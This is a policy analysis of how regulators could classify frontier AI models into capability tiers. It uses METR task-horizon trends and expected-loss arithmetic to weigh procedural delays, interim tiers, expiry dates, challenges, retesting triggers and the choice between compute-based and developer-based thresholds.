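The best-known measure of this kind is in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR estimates the length of software task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. For GPT-5, released in August 2025, the estimate was about 2 hours 17 minutes. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Sixteen hours is 2.8 doublings from GPT-5's figure, so if the newer model was near that limit, each doubling took a little over three months.

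Four months is therefore a slightly conservative working figure for *d*. Training compute doubles more slowly, about every six months according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). With *d* at four months, a Helsinki procedure of 5.5 months gives 2^(5.5/4), or about 2.6.

| Procedure | Length in months | Growth if *d* = 4 | Growth if *d* = 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One METR evaluation (two weeks) | 0.5 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
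| State Department decision | 3.9 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| Helsinki procedure | 5.5 | 2.6 | 1.9 |
| De Novo request | 9.1 | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| Reclassifying surgical staplers | 30 | about 180 | 32 |

A regulator can also start from the growth it is willing to accept. To keep growth under 50%, a procedure can last at most *d* × log₂(1.5), which is about ten weeks when *d* is four months. None of the completed procedures in the first table was that quick.

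The doubling time is more robust than the task lengths behind it. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to do each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, which would put the Helsinki factor between 2.4 and 2.9. But a systematic error in the human times could change the task lengths by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

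Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI ability has units of constant size like degrees Celsius. A growth factor of 2.6 therefore doesn't mean that models become 2.6 times as capable or 2.6 times as dangerous. Task length is one such measure. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than going from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

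METR's tasks are also tidier than most work, with clear instructions and answers that a computer can check. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared a projection on METR's scale with figures that OpenAI and Google published about work inside their companies. The projection for September 2026 was that AI would complete tasks 26.7 hours long 80% of the time. That length is 133 times OpenAI's figure (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). In METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add that these capabilities are becoming harder to measure.

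A model's danger also depends on factors such as who can use it and what safeguards surround it. A model could handle software tasks twice as long without being any more useful to someone making a weapon. But a gain in biology too small to show up in METR's figures might enable that person to succeed.

How much a delay matters also depends on how the tier is defined. The EU AI Act compares a model with the most advanced ones, so a decision can be out of date by the time it is made. Anthropic's higher weapons threshold uses a fixed baseline from 2023, so a correct decision about a model stays correct as its rivals improve. With a fixed baseline, the harm from delay comes mostly from what people do with the model in the meantime.

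### Which tier should apply in the meantime?

Let *p* be the probability that the higher tier is correct. Let *H* be the monthly harm if a model that belongs in the higher tier stays in the lower one, and *C* the monthly cost if a model that belongs in the lower tier is kept in the higher one. The expected monthly loss is *pH* in the lower tier and (1 − *p*)*C* in the higher tier. The higher tier is the better choice when

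pH > (1 − p)C, which means p > C ÷ (H + C).

Suppose a regulator thinks a model's hacking ability puts it in the higher of two tiers, and the developer disagrees. Wrongly placing the model in the higher tier would cost $20 million a month in lost sales and lost benefits to users, while wrongly placing it in the lower tier would do $180 million of harm a month. The higher tier then has the lower expected loss whenever the probability that the model belongs there is above 20 ÷ (20 + 180), or 10%. If testers put that probability at 30%, the expected loss is $54 million a month in the lower tier and $14 million in the higher one. Over a dispute of 5.5 months, using the higher tier would reduce the expected loss by $220 million, even though the developer is more likely than not to be right.

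Most of the researchers who assessed Anthropic's July models leaned towards thinking the models hadn't crossed the threshold for automated research. That is enough to keep the models in the lower tier if the test is whether they "more likely than not" crossed it, but probably not if a 10% chance is enough to move them up.

The trouble is that nobody knows *H* to within a factor of ten. With *C* fixed at $20 million, the cut-off changes enormously:

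| Monthly harm if the tier is too low | Use the higher tier when *p* exceeds |
| --- | --- |
| $20 million | 50% |
| $180 million | 10% |
| $2 billion | 1% |
| $20 billion | 0.1% |

If the uncertainty about *H* is unrelated to *p*, the regulator should use the average of the possible values, not the most likely one. For example, if there is a 90% chance that *H* is $20 million and a 10% chance that it is $20 billion, the average is about $2 billion and the cut-off is about 1%. Almost all of that average comes from the unlikely disaster. A regulator who takes the disaster seriously will therefore put nearly every disputed model in the higher tier, while one who dismisses it will wait until *p* reaches 50%. The two can use the formula to see that they disagree about *H* and not about the test results, but they can't use it to settle the disagreement.

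Splitting the tier into separate safeguards lets the cheap ones start at once while the dispute continues over the expensive ones. Suppose that, of the $20 million, screening users' requests costs $1 million a month and would prevent $60 million of harm if the model is dangerous. Delaying the release costs the other $19 million and would prevent the remaining $120 million. Screening is worthwhile when *p* is above 1.6%, but delay only when it is above about 14%. If *p* is 5%, the regulator should require screening and allow the release, whereas the all-or-nothing rule would have required neither safeguard.

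The formula also suggests that neither a developer nor an official should choose the interim tier alone. A developer bears most of *C* but only part of *H*. If it expects to pay for a tenth of the harm, its own cut-off is 20 ÷ 38, or 53%, while the public's is 10%. An official who gets blamed for disasters but not for delays has the opposite bias.

### Deadlines and expiry dates

When the FDA's Office of Combination Products misses its 60-day limit, the company's recommendation takes effect. A similar rule for AI tiers would stop an agency from delaying a dispute indefinitely, but it would give developers a reason to file when officials were busiest. The US government's model-testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has a budget of $15 million. In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) considers that too small to assess models systematically.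 An agency in that position would miss many deadlines, and some dangerous models would end up in the lower tier by default.

Making the higher tier automatic has the opposite fault, because officials could hold back a harmless model by doing nothing. A compromise would be to keep a disputed model in the higher tier for 60 days and let the agency extend that period once if it gives written reasons. After that, the developer's classification would apply until the agency decided. METR needs at least one to two weeks for an evaluation of about 1,000 runs, so 60 days would leave time for several standard tests. A laboratory trial with volunteers would be hard to finish in that time, and a hurried agency might grant the extension without much thought.

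Expiry dates deal with the slower problem of old categories filling up. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projected that by the end of 2028, 165 models would exceed the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP and 81 would exceed 10²⁶. A provisional AI tier could lapse after a year unless officials renewed it, as the 0Y521 controls on new export items do, so they would have to justify keeping last year's models in it.

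Letting a listing lapse could be a serious mistake if the tier is based on danger. A model that can help build a weapon doesn't become harmless because newer models are better at it. It may become less dangerous if defences improve, but somebody has to check. Expiry therefore works better for listings that officials made on thin evidence, or by comparing a model with the frontier, than for findings that a model can do a particular dangerous thing. Expiry also creates work. If each of those 165 models needed a yearly renewal, the agency would have to decide more than three every week.

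### Reusable tiers and published reasons

A successful De Novo request creates a device type that later makers can use. The AI equivalent would be a new tier, or a branch of an existing one, with its own tests and safeguards. The first developer of a new kind of system would propose them, and later developers would show that their systems were similar enough for the same tests and safeguards to apply.

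The FDA may eventually try something like this for medical products. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI and asked how to assess their risk. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) describes the discussion paper's two scales, one for how independently a device acts and one for how much harm a wrong output could do. The Chamber supports the approach but wants the FDA to refine it. The products range from tools that give patients information to systems that can start clinical orders, and a type could cover one part of that range.

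It is much harder to say when two general-purpose models are of the same type. The policy writer Dean Ball points out in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that developers update their models' weights almost weekly. A new model might therefore be compared with one approved last year that no longer exists in that form. Only the tests and safeguards could be reused, and each new model would still have to pass the tests itself, so this would save less work than a device predicate does.

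Publishing the reasons for decisions would make such a system more useful, because other developers could see which evidence mattered, and a court or reviewer could find gaps like the one in the titanium dioxide opinion. But the best evidence is often commercially valuable or dangerous to release. Some of Anthropic's redactions to METR's November assessment were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

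METR's way of handling redactions is worth copying. It kept the right to say whether its findings depended on the redacted material, and it published a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. A regulator could do the same and give its full reasons to a few cleared reviewers. Readers would still have to trust those reviewers, and the evidence may be ambiguous. METR said that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, so people who disagreed with its judgement couldn't test the alternatives. Naam called Anthropic's redactions irresponsible for a company that expected AI to double its pace of progress.

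### Outside challenges and set triggers

Outsiders can catch products classed too low, as a competitor did with explosive detectors in US export control. Rules for AI tiers could let rivals, researchers and employees submit evidence that a model belongs in a higher tier, and require the regulator to say within 30 days whether it will open a review. A challenge alone wouldn't change the model's tier.

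Competitors might use this right to slow each other down, and politicians might use it to punish companies they dislike. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) expects politicians to use an "FDA for AI" that way, and considers the risk especially high because people use AI to create speech. Requiring evidence would filter out some bad complaints, but also some good ones, since a researcher without access to the unrestricted model may have only a suspicion.

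An appeal outside the agency would give both sides some protection. Lawfare has described a self-regulatory body for AI, now under consideration inside the US executive branch, whose rules would bind every frontier developer. A developer could appeal to the government agency supervising the body and then to a federal court. Outsiders could use the same route only if the law gave them a right to appeal too.

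Fixed triggers for retesting would reduce the need for complaints. A developer might have to retest a model after giving it powerful tools, letting it work much longer on each problem or fine-tuning it on sensitive material, and after any serious incident. This is more predictable than waiting for an official to become worried. The triggers need to be events that a developer can't easily avoid or choose not to notice. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) warns that triggers that depend on finding a dangerous ability give developers "quite perverse incentives" not to look.

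With numerical triggers, companies could again design products to fit just under a limit, as Nvidia did with its H20 chip. Triggers can also stop working even if nobody games them. For example, a rule that required a review each time METR's measure of task length doubled would have been hard to apply after May 2026, when models approached the limit of what METR could measure.

Ball and Ramakrishnan outline another option without endorsing it. Large developers might have to report at regular intervals on any major new abilities in the models they are training, storing or using. Between reports, they might also have to disclose any decision likely to cause a large increase in ability or risk, whether they called the result a new model or an update. This would avoid most arguments about what counts as a new model. Developers would still have to judge what is "major", and they could still avoid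 looking closely for new abilities.

### Where the comparison fails

Device law depends heavily on what the maker says a product is for. A general-purpose model has no single purpose, and a company can build it into almost anything. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of an AI tutor or personal assistant that can read people's emotions, among many other abilities. The company using the agent may struggle to explain how and when the emotion recognition operates. Capability tiers avoid part of this problem because, like the hazard classes for chemicals, they don't depend on use.

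But a chemical's hazard is more stable than a model's. A model may do better on a test with more time to think, and METR has to choose suitable software and adjust it on practice tasks before measuring. A good result shows that a model has an ability, but a poor one may only show that the testers stopped too soon. Missing data count against the maker in a De Novo request, whereas too little effort in a capability test can help the developer by putting the model in a lower tier. A regulator should therefore ask how hard the testers tried before it accepts a low tier.

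Later changes cause more trouble. *Beyond Training* (2026) cites work by Pistillo and Villalobos on four ways to get frontier abilities from a model below a compute threshold: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing ones, expanding a model, or using far more compute when running it. Ball and Ramakrishnan add the case of a developer with two models, a very capable agent that lacks dangerous biological knowledge and a weaker model that has it. Each could belong in a low tier when tested alone, but the two together might not.

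There may be no one well placed to notice when a model needs reclassifying. *Regulating AI Agents* finds a similar problem in the EU's rules on privacy. Developers of the most powerful models have duties throughout a model's life but can't see much of what happens after release. The companies that use the models can see more, but many of their duties apply before they start using them. A reclassification procedure would need reports from both groups.

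Once a developer has published a model's weights, nobody can recall every copy. This changes the rule for interim status, because the harm may continue long after the dispute has ended, while the cost of holding the model back stops with the decision. If the dispute lasts *T* months and the harm lasts *L* months, the cut-off becomes

p > CT ÷ (HL + CT).

If a dispute lasts 5.5 months and harm lasts two years, as assumed earlier, the cut-off is 110 ÷ (4,320 + 110), or about 2.5%, compared with 10% for a model on the developer's own servers. The FDA can order a recall if it lets a dangerous device onto the market, so device procedures don't need such a large difference between the two cases.

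AI regulators would also have few cases to learn from. The FDA has about 1,700 device types, while Ball and Ramakrishnan count five to ten US firms developing frontier AI. The number of large models is growing, but a decision about one generation may be a poor guide to the next. A short explanation of why a particular test was convincing would probably stay useful longer than the tier assigned.

### Approve models, set thresholds or regulate developers?

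Researchers disagree about whether the government should approve models at all. *Certified Safe* (2024) set out a scheme for doing so but listed several preparations that should come first. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) treats the regulators of aircraft, medicines and nuclear power as possible examples to follow. It would have developers argue that a model is safe to release before they begin developing it. It expects such a system to be lawful in the United States and more agile than earlier approval regimes, because Congress could leave detailed rules to agencies. The durations in the first table give reason to doubt that it would be more agile, since agencies in several of those cases already had that kind of freedom.

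*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes heavier oversight for systems above a compute threshold, which would rise over time so that only a few systems are covered. Access to the newest chips could depend on taking part, which would give the government leverage over developers that most product regulators lack.

Critics respond that requiring approval would do a lot of harm and provide little protection. Lyons (2026) expects serious harm to innovation and competition (*White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, American Enterprise Institute). The Center for Data Innovation (2026) prefers CAISI's cooperative testing to the EU's system of duties and penalties (*Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*). Developers may indeed show less to a tester that can block their product. But the critics' argument is weaker when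 a developer refuses to cooperate, which is the case a mandatory system is meant to handle.

Both camps object to the present American arrangement. An executive order of June 2026 set up voluntary evaluations and, as the Cato Institute notes, said that it should not be read as a licensing system. Yet *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, from ARI, an advocacy group that wants federal safety rules, reports that the administration regularly prevents releases "based on unspecified criteria". Sexton concludes that vetting should be mandatory and properly funded, while Cato fears that a formal power would make political retaliation easier. They disagree mainly about whether written rules would restrain officials or help them retaliate, and the answer would depend heavily on whether officials had to publish their reasons and whether their decisions could be appealed to a court.

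Supporters of compute thresholds mostly defend them as a first filter for choosing which models get extra scrutiny. *Beyond Training* calls them a useful pre-screen but notes that they leave out what happens after training. Caputo (2025) explains that they appealed because regulators could see who was buying the resources for a large training run and roughly predict what it would produce. That works less well when gains come from methods other than large training runs. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that the EU, the United States and Britain all relied on developers' figures and had no independent technical means of checking them.

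Lowering the compute threshold enough to catch small but dangerous models would also block ordinary academic research. *Small models, big threats* (2026) compared the compute needed for harmful campaigns with that needed for ordinary research and business. An attacker could produce hundreds of millions of pieces of synthetic content with the compute used in one academic experiment.

In *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, Maldonado wants Congress to have CAISI write a definition based on dangerous capabilities and update it regularly. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses a threshold that moves automatically, covering any general-purpose system no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of tests. If the length of tasks that AI can complete doubles every four months, it grows eightfold in a year, so this definition covers a fairly wide range of systems. The paper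 acknowledges that it could still miss a specialised model that scores badly on general tests but is dangerous in one field.

Ball and Ramakrishnan think all these definitions cover the wrong thing. They argue that a drug seldom becomes riskier because of what its maker does after shipping it, but a bank can make a safe product dangerous overnight through poor management. They see frontier AI as more like banking. Their sample law would cover any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research, and its duties could extend to risks that no model test would detect, such as theft of research secrets or sabotage by an employee.

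*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) objects that rules based on a company's size can miss small firms with influential models, such as the Chinese company DeepSeek. Such rules can also cover large companies in other industries that are only experimenting with AI. Ball and Ramakrishnan's trigger largely avoids the second problem because it counts spending on advanced AI rather than total revenue. Ball and Ramakrishnan also expect courts to recognize when a developer splits its spending among subsidiaries to avoid the trigger, since so few companies could plausibly be at the frontier.

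They have less to offer on small firms. They write that "we do not have any very good answer" if dangerous abilities spread to models well behind the frontier. They would still regulate the leading developers and would spend heavily on making critical infrastructure harder to attack. The California report doesn't have a complete alternative either. It finds thresholds based on risk evaluations and real-world impact promising, but warns that developers may not know how people are using their models, especially once the weights are public.

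The two approaches can be combined, and Ball and Ramakrishnan accept a mixed trigger as a sensible intermediate step. California's SB 53 already combines training compute with revenue, but only to determine which companies its main duties cover. A dispute over whether one of those companies' models belongs in a higher tier would still need a separate procedure.
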